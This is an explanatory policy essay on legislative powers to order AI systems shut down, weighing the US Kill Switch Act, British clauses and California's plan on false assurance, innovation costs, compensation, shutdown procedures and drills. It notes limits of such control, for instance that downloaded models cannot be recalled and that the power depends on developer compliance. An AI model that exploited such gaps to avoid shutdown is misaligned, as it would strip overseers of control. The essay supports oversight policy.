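A shutdown power might also make ministers and the public feel safer than they are. It can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and the Kill Switch Act depends on the developer being willing and able to obey. A power that stopped an attack from one British data centre would still be worth having, even if the next attack came from abroad. The risk of false assurance is greatest if a government treats the power as a substitute for safety testing. California's plan tries to avoid this by combining the two.

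Another objection is that a shutdown power would discourage innovation. Companies would have to pay for equipment and drills, and an official might shut down a harmless system by mistake. The British clauses might lead investors to build data centres in countries with no such rules. The Kill Switch Act limits these burdens by covering only very expensive systems with large revenues and exempting personal, academic and non-commercial use.

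Supporters can also point to the continuous brakes that Congress required on trains in 1893, which cost money but let railways run heavier trains faster. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a driver controls the brakes on a train, while a minister who knows much less about the system would control a shutdown order. Compensation for mistaken orders would make the power easier for companies to accept. NC12 lets the High Court award it in some cases, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention it.

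The most practical objection is that nobody knows whether the shutdown procedures would work. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to write binding rules on shutdown capability within 90 days, but would give it 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might have to build the capability before seeing the standards. The bill also doesn't expressly require drills, whereas both British clauses do.

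A drill that cut power to a whole data centre could take a hospital's records offline. An operator could instead start by isolating a test account, then a few racks with no critical customers, and time each step. If finding and disconnecting one customer's machines took six hours in a drill, the operator and the government would have a chance to fix the problem before an attack.
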